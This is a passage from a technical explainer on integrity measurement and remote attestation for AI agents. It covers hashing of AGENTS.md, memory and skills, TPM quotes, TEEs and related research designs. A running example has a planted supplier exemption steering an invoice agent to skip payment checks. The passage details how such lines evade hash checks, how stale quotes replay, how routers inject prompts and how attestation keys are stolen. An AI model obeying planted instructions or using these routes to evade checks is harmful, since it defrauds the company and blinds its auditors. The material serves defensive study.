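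An agent restarts far more often than its machine does. The invoice agent begins a session every morning, perhaps on a server that runs for months, and the register does not return to zero between sessions. The verifier would therefore need every session's log since the last full restart of the machine. Linux has a similar problem with a soft restart, which loads a new kernel without resetting the hardware, so the verifier needs the logs from before and after the restart.

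By default, IMA also doesn't log a file version again if it has already logged the same hash. If an attacker repeatedly swaps the approved AGENTS.md for an altered one and back, the log will show that both versions were opened, but not which one the agent read in a given session. To record that, an operator has to change the default or have the harness make an entry for every session.

### What the record has to cover

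A clean record means little if the agent also loaded text that nobody hashed. For a typical agent, the record has to include:

- **The harness's program files, plugins, settings and hooks.** Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could each write to their own settings file in the mode that skips permission checks.
- **Every instruction file the loader finds, including imported files and files in parent folders.** Checking a fixed list of files would miss a newly added AGENTS.override.md, which Codex reads in place of AGENTS.md.
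- **Memory files**, and any notes that the agent looks up later in the session.
- **Skills**, with another entry for the full text and any scripts when the agent uses them.
- **Tool descriptions.** The model reads these as part of its context, so a description can contain instructions. Li and colleagues note that a description can change after the user has installed the tool.
- **The saved transcript**, if the harness resumes an old session. When Li and colleagues deleted a memory file, its text remained in the transcript.
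- **The name and version of the model.**

Emails, web pages and invoices arrive after the session has started. The harness can hash and log each one as it arrives, which would help an investigator work out what the agent had read before it wrote a suspicious note. But an invoice that arrived this morning has no approved hash to compare against, so these log entries can't show that anything is wrong.

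IMA measures files, so it can cover only part of this list. If the harness downloads tool descriptions and keeps them in working memory, IMA does not measure them, so the harness has to record them.

An operator could avoid the list by hashing the whole context just before each call to the model, which would cover any line that a hook had added. However, the context also contains the date and the conversation so far, so its hash is different every time and there is no baseline to compare it with. Hashing the parts separately and keeping a full copy of the context would be more useful, because an investigator who finds a mismatch could then read what the model received.

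### Changes between check and use

Suppose a script hashes MEMORY.md at 6:00 and the invoice agent starts at 6:05. If an attacker adds the exemption at 6:02 and removes it at 6:10, the agent loads it into the session, but both that morning's check and the next one hash the clean file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap.

*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a daily file check at the authors' small firm, Workloft. The firm recorded hashes for all 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages on its main agent machine. A scan at 4:00 every morning takes about six seconds and sends an alert listing any changed files. In the firm's own test, the hash check caught a line added to a skill's instructions, which the existing configuration scan had missed, and an edit that kept the file's size and faked its timestamp. But a line added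 at 4:01 could steer an agent for almost a day before anyone got an alert, and a line added and removed between scans would never trigger one.

IMA narrows the gap by hashing a file when a program opens it, but another program can still change the file during or after the measurement. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, this can happen when a program opens a file for reading while another already has it open for writing, or opens a file for writing while another is reading it. IMA can't prevent either case through measurement alone, so it logs a violation to show that the recorded hash may be unreliable.

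A simpler solution for an agent is to have the harness read the file once into working memory, hash that copy, and put the same copy into the context. Later changes to the file on disk have no effect until the harness reads it again. A harness that rereads a file during a session, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md, has to measure it again each time. The method also depends on the harness not changing the copy between hashing it and calling the model. IMA does not cover changes made in working memory after the measurement, according to its documentation.

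The agent can cause a similar problem by writing to a file it read before the latest change. If the operator deletes the exemption from MEMORY.md while the agent is working, and the agent then saves its earlier version with a new note at the end, the exemption returns. Li and colleagues tested for this in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by scripting the tool calls. A shell command overwrote the newer text in all three products, as did the file-writing tools in Codex and Gemini CLI. Claude Code's file-writing tool detected the change and rejected the write. When a real model made the decisions, it kept the other edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file or adding to the end of it. The risk therefore seems small in practice, but in most cases the protection comes from the model's behavior rather than a check. An operator should stop the agent before removing a planted line.

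### When the baseline is already bad

A hash comparison finds differences from the baseline, so it can't find a bad line that the baseline already contains. If the operator starts hashing the invoice agent's files a week after someone planted the exemption, the version containing the exemption becomes the approved one.

Automatic repair makes this worse. *soul-guardian*, a file monitor for OpenClaw available on the skill-sharing site ClawHub, restores SOUL.md and AGENTS.md to their approved baselines whenever they change. If AGENTS.md contained a malicious rule when the user set up the monitor, and the finance department later deleted the rule, the monitor would put it back. A security scan of the tool published on ClawHub warns of this and advises users to inspect the baselines before turning on automatic repair.

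Computer makers deal with the problem by supplying the baseline themselves. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes a process for firmware in which the maker issues a manifest of reference values and a verifier compares the machine's log and registers with it. An agent's baselines would have to come from several places. The harness's developer could publish a hash for each release, and the finance department could supply the approved AGENTS.md. Trent's *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (2026) advises companies to keep skills in a version-controlled repository, require a review and a short security checklist for every change, and install from one specific version. This also leaves a history, so an investigator can find out when a bad line was added and who approved it.

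Workloft doesn't accept a changed skill as its new baseline until the change is 14 days old, unless someone overrides the rule and gives a written reason. The delay gives other users time to discover a malicious update to a popular skill. It helps much less against a line written for one company, such as the supplier exemption, because nobody else will see it.

### What a signature on a prompt or skill shows

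A signature protects a baseline only while the attacker cannot access the private key, so *IMA and EVM Concepts* recommends keeping the key off the machine that checks the signatures.

A signed text can be harmful even when the signing key is secure. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software, in which attackers compromised the machine-learning package Ultralytics in December 2024. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process, so they carried valid signed statements of origin. The attackers used a stolen access token to upload a later batch, which had no such statements. The difference helped investigators reconstruct the attack, but a user who checked only for a valid statement would have accepted the first batch.

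For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be asking the finance manager to approve a new AGENTS.md with twenty small edits, one of which exempts the supplier. If the manager signs the file, it passes every later check.

An attacker may also reuse a text that someone signed for another purpose. An IMA signature covers a file's content but not its name, so a program called `mv` still passes if someone renames it `rm`. Similarly, a company might have signed another AGENTS.md for a department that pays small bills after a single check. If an attacker copied that file into the invoice agent's folder, it would have a valid signature but the wrong rule. An old version of the right file can cause the same problem. The signed text should therefore identify the agent it is for and include a version number, and the loader should reject any number lower than one it has already seen.

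Many agents don't reach the point where these problems arise. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that skills install without signatures and without manifests that limit their permissions. They based this on an analysis of documentation and design and didn't test it in their experiments. It is unclear whether any major vendor has added signing since then. Workloft was still building its own hash list on December 5, 2026, after reports that attackers were spreading malicious copies of popular skills.

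### Memory has no fixed right value

Because the agent rewrites MEMORY.md every day, a changed hash there tells the operator nothing they didn't expect.

IMA has a setting for files that change legitimately. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel can check a file's hash whenever a program reads it and update the stored hash after a program writes to it. This detects changes made to the file on disk while the system is off. But when the invoice agent saves the exemption to MEMORY.md normally, the kernel updates the stored hash, and the next morning's check passes.

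The operator can at least stop changes in memory from obscuring changes elsewhere. In the worked example, the skill comes after MEMORY.md, so the final register value would change every day even if nobody touched the skill. coreboot, an open-source replacement for a computer's built-in firmware, separates stable data from data that changes. coreboot's *Measured Boot* assigns the files for the first stage of startup to register 2, and TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* lists register 3 for data that changes as the machine runs. An agent could use one register for the harness, system prompt, AGENTS.md and skill, and another for MEMORY.md. The first register's value should then change only when someone approves a change, so any other difference is worth investigating.

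The second register can still show that the MEMORY.md an investigator is reading is the version the agent loaded on a particular day. Judging whether the notes are acceptable takes a different kind of check, such as rules about who may write what to memory.

### Four designs for agents

Metere, Zhou, and the team of Nguyen and Husain have each designed agent checks that do more than hash a folder, and people already use a tool called soul-guardian. None of the four reliably catches the supplier exemption in MEMORY.md.

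*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes signed manifests for skills. A manifest names the signer and lists the actions the skill may take, such as writing to certain files or making payments. At startup, before the agent reads anything from outside, the harness checks that it recognizes the signer and that the signature matches both the manifest and the skill's text. If any check fails, the harness does not load the skill. The agent can't change a loaded skill during the session without a logged approval, and the new version must be verified before the next session.

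Metere stresses that a signature means only that someone "endorsed the artifact at some point", so the manifest also gives a verification level. For an unverified skill, a person has to approve every action that the harness can't reverse. At the next level, a trusted signer has examined the skill, and the harness allows the actions on its list without a person's approval. Higher levels require adversarial testing or a formal proof.

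The levels limit what kinds of action a skill can take, but the supplier exemption only involves approving payments, which the invoice agent already has permission to do. If someone put the exemption into the invoice-matching skill before the examiner signed it, and the examiner missed the exemption, the resulting payments would be within the skill's declared permissions. Metere's threat model also leaves out an attacker who has stolen the signing key or altered the harness, and it doesn't assume that the machine has a TPM.

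*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) ties an agent's digital certificate to its tools. The certificate contains a SHA-256 hash of the full tool list, including each tool's version, permissions and code. When the agent requests access, a verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and refuses the request if the result doesn't match the hash in the certificate. If an agent certified for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, its certificate stops working until a person or organization authorizes it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without affecting the certificate as long as the description stayed the same.

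Zhou leaves memories and user preferences out of the hash, reasoning that tools determine which actions are possible, while memory and conversation determine which of those actions the agent chooses. The certificate therefore stays valid when the agent makes a note, but it also stays valid when poisoned memory changes the agent's choices. To address this, Zhou adds a separate tamper-evident log of interactions, which investigators can use afterwards to trace where the poisoned text came in.

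*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for agents that send requests between organizations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI checks the model, one selected tool and a hash of the system prompt against approved values. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulated federation, using five models and five wordings of each attack. Without the check, attacks that replaced the agent's system prompt failed 27% of the time, because the model refused to go along with them; with the check, they always failed. Swapping in a different model always succeeded without the check, because the new model carried out its task, and never succeeded with the check.

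The 100% figures are good evidence that the comparison works, but they don't show that an attacker couldn't bypass it. In these tests, the attacker changed the prompt and left the checking code alone. That code ran in the same process as the agent, produced no signed report, and ran only once, when a request first entered the federation. An attacker with loader-level control could disable it. The researchers' downloadable version uses signed reports, but the calling agent's host supplies them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that this version can't detect false reports from a compromised host.

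ATI also doesn't address instructions hidden in data the agent reads. Those attacks failed 51% of the time with no defenses and 52% with all defenses on. The system-prompt hash would cover MEMORY.md only if the harness put memory into the system prompt before the check, and then every legitimate note would make the agent fail the check.

soul-guardian is the only one of the four designs that watches MEMORY.md directly. It compares seven OpenClaw files with SHA-256 baselines, restores two of them, and only sends an alert when any of the other five changes. MEMORY.md is in the second group. The monitor ignores the daily notes by default, so a line that starts there causes no alert until it reaches MEMORY.md. At that point, the operator gets the same kind of alert as for any harmless note. The alert comes with a record of the changed lines, which is more useful than a hash alone, but only if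 someone reads it every time.

Like Nix's Memory Guard, soul-guardian keeps its baselines in the agent's workspace by default, though its instructions advise users to move them elsewhere. ClawHub recommends having the agent run the check. The monitor can also run continuously as a separate program, for example checking every 30 seconds, without involving the model.

| Design | What it compares with a baseline | When | Supplier exemption in MEMORY.md |
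|---|---|---|---|
| Signed skill manifests (Metere) | Each skill's text and declared permissions | At startup | Not covered |
| Capability-bound certificates (Zhou) | The tool list, including versions and permissions | When the agent requests access | Left out on purpose |
| ATI (Nguyen and Husain) | The model, one tool and the system prompt | Once, when a request enters | Not covered unless memory is part of the system prompt |
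| soul-guardian (ClawHub) | Seven workspace files | When the agent runs it, on a schedule or continuously | Causes an alert, as any other change does |

### What measurement finds at each level

Measuring the text works well for the parts that people write. If the attacker adds the exemption to AGENTS.md or the skill, the hash no longer matches a good baseline, and the attacker doesn't control the program that calculates the hash. If the line is in MEMORY.md, the record shows that the file changed, but not whether the attacker or the agent changed it.

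Whether measurement detects a change at loader level depends on what measures the harness. If the operating system hashes the harness, its plugins and its settings before they load, the change appears as a wrong hash even though MEMORY.md on disk is clean. If only the harness does the measuring, its record is no more trustworthy than the harness itself. The operating system's hashes also won't reveal an attack that alters the running harness without changing any file.

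A host-level attacker may control the kernel that does the hashing. openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)* describes a version of IMA that keeps its baselines in kernel memory, and notes that this assumes nobody can tamper with that memory. Measured boot helps if the attacker changed the kernel's files, because an earlier stage hashes the kernel before it runs, but not if the attacker broke into a kernel that started out clean. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM may itself be software run by the rental company, which could then falsify the registers.

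Measuring files does not detect a change to the model itself, because every file still matches its baseline. The operator can record the model name the harness requests, which would reveal a switch to a different model in the harness's settings. But if the model runs on the provider's servers, the operator has no weights to hash, and an altered model can keep the same name.

| Level | Exemption visible in the measurements? | What the result depends on |
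|---|---|---|
| Text-level | Yes in AGENTS.md or the skill; in MEMORY.md, only as one change among many | A good baseline, and hashing the same copy that the agent reads |
| Loader-level | Yes, as a changed harness, plugin or setting | The operating system measures the harness before it runs |
| Host-level | Sometimes, as a changed kernel | The attacker changed files that load at startup, and the TPM is out of the attacker's reach |
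| Model-level | No | The customer cannot hash the provider's weights |

An operator normally reads a TPM's register values through the machine's operating system, so an attacker who controls the host could display false values even when the TPM holds the correct ones. To rule that out, the TPM has to sign the values so that someone can check them on another machine.

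## Remote attestation: proving to an outsider what was loaded

In remote attestation, a machine sends an outside party a signed report of what it has loaded, and that party checks it. The TPM or a similar chip signs the report, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't forge the signature. This could help an overseer who suspects the operator of adding the supplier exemption.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

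The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in January 2023. The attester is the machine that reports on itself, and its report is the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for example by agreeing to send the machine confidential data. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes two supporting roles from the RFC. An endorser, such as the chip's maker, vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and a reference-value provider supplies the expected measurements.

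Suppose a supplier suspects that a rival's invoices skip the second check, and hires an auditor. The supplier is the relying party, the auditor is the verifier, and the company's server is the attester. The harness's developer can supply its expected hash. The finance department could do the same for AGENTS.md, but an auditor who suspects the company should read the file before hashing it, because a dishonest operator could supply the hash of a version that already contains the exemption.

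### One exchange, step by step

1. The auditor's computer picks a long random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the company's server as a challenge.
2. The server passes the nonce to its TPM, whose registers already hold the measurements of the harness and the files it loaded.
3. The TPM hashes the register values and signs the result together with the nonce, using a private key that stays inside the chip. The signed statement is a quote.
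4. The server returns the quote and the log of individual measurements.
5. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM, that the nonce is the one from step 1, that the log reproduces the register values, and that each hash in the log is an expected one.

MEMORY.md has no expected hash, so for that file the exchange shows only which version the agent loaded.

A dishonest operator could forward the challenge to a second, clean server. The signed report would then be genuine and recent but describe the wrong machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the attested software includes the public key of its encrypted connection in the report. This ties the report to the connection the auditor is using, but it doesn't show that the same server pays the invoices. A stronger design attaches a signed report to each result the agent produces.

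### Old reports that still pass

Without the nonce, the company could save a quote on Monday, add the exemption to AGENTS.md on Tuesday, and send Monday's quote to the auditor on Wednesday. The quote's signature would still be valid, and all its hashes would be correct.

Sokolov found that this worked with two parts of Project Veraison, an open-source verifier and reference implementation of RFC 9334. In the tests, an emulated TPM recorded the outcome of one agent action in a register and signed a quote. Veraison accepted the genuine quote and rejected one with a different outcome and one with a single altered byte. But it also accepted an old quote in a new session.

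Veraison generated a nonce for each session and repeated it in its signed result, which made it look as if the nonce had been checked. But its code for this type of TPM quote never compared the session's nonce with the one inside the quote. Sokolov found the same omission by reading the code for Veraison's other TPM format. The code for three other kinds of hardware did make the comparison. Using an emulated TPM doesn't weaken the finding, because the fault was in the verifier.

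The repair added one line of code that exposed the nonce inside the quote and a short rule that compared it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a later one. Sokolov reported the problem on June 28, 2026. A contributor's July 10 change, which a maintainer approved, exposes the nonce and adds replay tests but doesn't include Sokolov's comparison rule. An operator who relies on these parts of Veraison should therefore test whether it rejects an old quote.

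### Trusted execution environments

A TPM records what the operating system loaded, but it doesn't stop the operating system from tampering with the agent afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read or change what is inside. Newer TEEs can hold a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the TEE's starting contents and signs a report of the measurement.

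This removes the administrator and the server's owner from the list of parties the auditor must trust, as long as the hardware works. The auditor still has to trust:

- **The hardware's maker**, or a cloud company that takes its place. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, depend on Amazon's own hypervisor to measure the code correctly.
- **The code inside the TEE.** *The Proxy Knows Too Much* makes the point that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A hash is evidence of good code only if someone has audited the source and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it.
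- **The verifier's own software**, which can leave out a check, as Veraison's did.
- **The list of expected values.** *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that this list also has to be up to date. An old one might still approve a harness with a known security hole.

The hardware's measurement covers what was in the TEE at launch. If a program inside later opens AGENTS.md, the hardware doesn't hash that file, so the program has to hash it and put the hash into a signed report.

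### Omega: measuring an agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for running agents on a cloud server whose owner the user doesn't trust. Omega places many agents in one confidential virtual machine and connects them to a model running on a graphics processor (GPU) with similar protections.

Omega divides the virtual machine into three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top level keeps the measurements in its own software TPM, which the lower levels cannot access. The middle level holds the platform software that starts agents and controls their access to tools. The agents and the model run at the bottom level, isolated from one another.

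The hardware measures the monitor before launch. During startup, the software TPM records the platform software, and Omega checks the GPU's own attestation report. When the user first connects, Omega returns a signed report on all of this that includes the user's nonce and a key for the encrypted connection. The first time the user runs an agent, Omega hashes its code, its access policy and the model, and keeps the results. For each later request, it measures only the new parts, which are the user's input, the user's policy and the agent's result. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

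| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | Once, when a user first connects |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | At first use, then reused |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | At first use, then reused |
| Input and result | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

Attestation therefore takes about 26 seconds for the first request and a fifth of a second for later ones. Excluding attestation, each step of an agent's work took on average 36% longer on Omega than in ordinary containers (a lightweight way of separating programs) and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Omega started an agent about 181 times faster than a system that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

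Bodea and colleagues also tested Omega's access policies against five kinds of attack that used planted text to make the agent do things such as email private data. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without policies and never with them, although blocking one kind depended on the user refusing to confirm a changed payment. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the result shows that Omega enforces its policies but doesn't show that an operator would have thought of the right ones.

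The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to show that if a user accepts Omega's report, a genuine copy of Omega produced the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works. It also covers only the design, not the prototype, which lacked the separation between privilege levels and ran without the measured startup during tests. The times above are therefore good estimates of overhead, but the tests don't show that the full chain of protection holds against an attacker.

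If the company packaged AGENTS.md with the invoice agent's code, an exemption added to that file would show up in Omega as a changed hash. An exemption in MEMORY.md might not show up, because Bodea and colleagues don't list long-term memory among the components in the signed report. Omega does encrypt an agent's long-term memory and number the entries, so the cloud company can't edit them or restore an old version unnoticed. But if the agent itself saved the exemption after reading an email, Omega would protect that entry like any other.

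### Proof-of-Guardrail: an attested wrapper around a private agent

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks the ones that break its rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves to a user of somebody else's agent that a particular guardrail ran, without making the developer reveal the agent. Otherwise, the user has to trust the developer's claim that the agent runs a guardrail.

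The developer starts a public wrapper program, f, inside a TEE. It contains the guardrail, and the TEE measures it at launch. Only then does the wrapper load the developer's private agent, s. When a user sends a message x, the agent works under the guardrail's control and produces a reply r. The TEE signs a report with two values:

- m, the measurement of f
- d = Hash(x, r), which ties the report to this message and this reply

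The user calculates m from the published code and d from the conversation, then checks both values and the signature.

Jin and colleagues tested this with an OpenClaw agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the reply in another 100. The checks caught every change. The TEE made both the guardrail and the agent slower.

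| Task | Average without TEE | Average with TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check (Llama Guard 3) | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Reply to a question from a safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 28% |
| Reply to a factual question | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Signing a report took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that would otherwise be enough to run OpenClaw. The ratio is large partly because the ordinary machine is so cheap. The more expensive server costs about $140 a month, which is little for a company that uses the agent to pay invoices.

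The private agent s appears in neither m nor d. If someone adds the supplier exemption to the invoice agent's MEMORY.md, m doesn't change because the wrapper is still the same program. The agent's reply may change, but d is the hash of whatever reply it gave, so every check still passes. The same would happen if the exemption were added to the system prompt or AGENTS.md. This follows from the decision to keep the agent private, and Jin and colleagues state that their system proves only that the guardrail ran.

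A guardrail also makes mistakes. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the safety check flagged only 54% of unsafe messages. A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. The agent might also bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, so the researchers suggest restricting s to plain prompts. That would severely limit OpenClaw, which runs commands as part of its normal work.

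With a different guardrail, the company could still use this design against the exemption. A rule in the measured wrapper could block any payment that lacks a matching delivery record, regardless of what the agent's notes contain. The auditor would then check the rule and wouldn't need to know what is in MEMORY.md.

### From "this text was loaded" to "the agent behaves as approved"

A perfect attestation report on AGENTS.md gives an auditor only some of the premises needed to conclude that every invoice gets its second check.

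| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The report is genuine and answers the auditor's own challenge | Attestation, if the hardware's key is safe and the verifier checks the nonce |
| The approved harness was running | Attestation |
| The harness put the measured text into the context unchanged | A review of the harness's source code |
| The approved text contains the right rules | Someone who has read it and knows the business |
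| The approved model received the text | Attestation, if the model runs on measured hardware |
| Nothing else in the context overrode the rules | Checks on memory, incoming messages and tool results |
| The model follows the rules | Tests of the model and monitoring of what the agent does |

The last two premises are the weakest for the invoice agent. Even if AGENTS.md matches its approved hash, MEMORY.md can contain an exception to it. A model also doesn't always follow the instructions in its files. Claude Opus 4.7 usually didn't follow the planted rules in the *Bad Memory* experiment, and a model might not follow a legitimate rule either.

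*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the systems that companies use to identify agents to one another. These systems authenticate "the container", such as a running process or a certificate, but not the model's weights, the system prompt or the reason for the agent's next action. A correctly identified agent can therefore exceed its mandate moments after it is identified.

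Attestation lets an outsider detect changes to AGENTS.md, the skill or the harness. A TEE also keeps out an attacker who controls the machine beneath it. A hash of the model's weights reveals a replaced model, but not an alteration that was already in the approved weights. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as Omega's protection against a backdoor from the model's provider. This works only if the user has the hash of a clean model to compare against.

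### When the model runs on a provider's servers

Many agents send their context to a model that runs on another company's servers, as Jin and colleagues did with GPT-5.1. Their measured wrapper fixes which services the agent can call and can confirm that it has reached the genuine provider. The provider then handles the context outside the TEE, and Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the provider.

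*VET Your Agent* (2025) considers three ways to prove what such an agent did: cryptographic proofs of a computation, TEEs, and having several parties repeat the work. It concludes that none is sufficient alone. Cryptographic proofs suit small programs better than models with billions of parameters. A TEE can hold a large model, but only the provider can put its own model in one.

The request may also pass through a router, a service that forwards requests to different providers. A dishonest router could add the supplier exemption in transit, and every file and measurement on the company's machine would still be correct. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside attested TEEs. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of requests and responses, which can reveal many changes made in transit. But *AEX* states that it doesn't prove which exact weights the provider used or that the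 provider added no hidden prompt.

A provider that ran its model in a TEE could issue a receipt for each call. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a format for these receipts. After the model handles a request, the program in the TEE signs a receipt containing hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation document. Version 02 of the draft, dated July 5, 2026, is labeled "work in progress" and expires on January 6, 2027.

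The receipt covers the system prompt only as part of a hash of the whole request. If the invoice agent's harness sends its system prompt, AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md and today's invoice together, that hash covers them all. Adding the exemption changes the hash, but so does every new invoice, so an auditor can't tell from the hash alone whether the instructions have changed. An auditor with a copy of the request can confirm that it matches the hash and then read the exemption. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for the system prompt, the user's input, retrieved text and tool results as candidates for a future version. Providers can't add them now, because a program that checks receipts must reject any receipt with unknown fields.

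Several other limits would matter to the auditor:

- The program in the TEE decides what counts as the request. If it adds hidden instructions after calculating the hash, the receipt doesn't cover them.
- The hardware's attestation usually dates from when the program started. A nonce can show that a receipt is recent, but only to the party that chose the nonce.
- A receipt covers one call, and nothing in the format shows that the set is complete. The company could withhold the receipts for the exempt supplier's invoices.
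- The receipt doesn't attest the GPU, even if the model ran on one.

### Linking a model to its audit

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation from a model's identity to its test results. Its protocol lets a user confirm that a reply came from a model with a particular score, while the provider's weights and the auditor's test questions stay secret.

The provider encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its test program and questions, and both send them to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs the test. The TEE signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to the score, and publishes it in a public log. Later, another TEE loads the model for users and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the score, the user's prompt and the reply.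 Before the audit, the provider can also have a TEE compress the model and certify that the smaller version came from the larger one.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. For 100,000 tokens, it cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio without the TEE, and with it the ratio is about 48. Most of the extra cost comes from running the model on an ordinary processor, and they estimate that using a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

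For the invoice agent, such a score would measure how the model handles test questions without the company's AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md. A model that passed every test might still obey the exemption. The design also starts each session with no stored data, so the harness would have to send the agent's memory as part of the prompt. The signed statement would then cover the exemption, which anyone with a copy of the prompt could find.

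### Secret prompts and attested properties

Companies often treat their prompts as trade secrets, but a company can publish the hash of its system prompt without the text. An outsider can then see whether the prompt has changed, but not what it contains. A company that included the exemption from the start would publish the same hash every day.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a TEE can prove that a particular program ran, but this doesn't persuade anyone that the program is safe unless they can read it. For secret code, the survey describes using a language model inside a TEE to read the code, look for vulnerabilities and backdoors, and score it. The signed report ties the score to the code's hash, and the code never leaves the TEE.

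The same approach could work for secret instructions. The auditor would choose the reviewing model and the question, such as "Does any supplier get fewer checks than the others?" This is much better than asking whether anything looks suspicious, because a model can answer it without inside knowledge of the company. But a planted line could also include text aimed at the reviewing model, and attestation would prove only that this model gave this answer. MEMORY.md would also need a new review after every change.

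This is close to property attestation, which *PAL*M* (2026) applies to large generative models. In property attestation, the verifier checks whether a machine's configuration has some property, such as having come from a certain set of training data, rather than whether it matches one exact configuration, as in ordinary attestation. For each property, a program on the attester's machine measures the relevant inputs and outputs, and the verifier gets the expected values from a trusted party. An earlier system, Laminator, did this for training data, models and training runs inside Intel's SGX, one type of TEE.

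Attesting to a file's properties instead of its hash suits files that change for good reasons. If the finance department corrects a spelling mistake in AGENTS.md, the hash changes but the rule about second checks doesn't. A program can easily check some useful properties, such as whether every loaded skill is on an approved list. Checking that no sentence in MEMORY.md exempts a supplier is much harder, because the program has to interpret the notes, and the attested result is only as reliable as that interpretation.

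### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs assume that nobody can get the hardware's attestation key. An attacker who has it can sign a report containing any measurements they choose, along with the auditor's latest nonce, and the report will pass every check.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers that use DDR5, the current type of memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack uses a device that costs less than $1,000 to build, and in some cases it extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that the attack affects both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and that attackers can also use the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's protected GPUs.

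The device sits between the memory and the processor and records the traffic. The data is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognize when data repeats there. Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025, exploits the same weakness. A full fix requires changing the processor, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

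These attacks require physical access to install a device in the machine, so the danger depends on whom the auditor suspects. A company suspected of planting the exemption has that access if it owns the server, but can't easily get it if the server is in a large cloud provider's data center. An auditor should ask where the machine is and who can open it, because the hardware's signature alone doesn't show this. *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organization's endorsement to the hardware's evidence.

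Guarding the building doesn't stop an attack carried out entirely in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan generation of server processors. An auditor could refuse reports from Milan processors, but only if they knew about the attack.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. A forger would then have to break every TEE that the auditor insists on. But each additional TEE holds another copy of the secret model and test questions, and an attacker needs to break only one TEE to steal them.

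## Diverse double-compiling and independent recomputation

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. An overseer who doesn't want to depend on a signature can repeat the work with independent tools and compare the results. The best-developed method of this kind is diverse double-compiling (DDC), which detects compilers altered in the way Thompson described. Henry Spencer outlined it in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler later named it, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

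### How the method works

Suppose a tester has a suspect compiler, A, and the source code, s, from which its maker says it was built. The tester also has a second compiler, T, that somebody else wrote. Let c(x, y) stand for the program that compiler y produces from source x. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile s with A, and check that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile s with T. The result, c(s, T), is stage one.
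3. Run stage one to compile s again. The result, c(s, c(s, T)), is stage two.
4. Compare stage two with A, bit for bit.

Step 1 is a control. If it fails, the tester has probably not reproduced the maker's build settings, and the later comparison would fail for the same reason. An altered compiler can still pass, because it copies its alteration into the new version.

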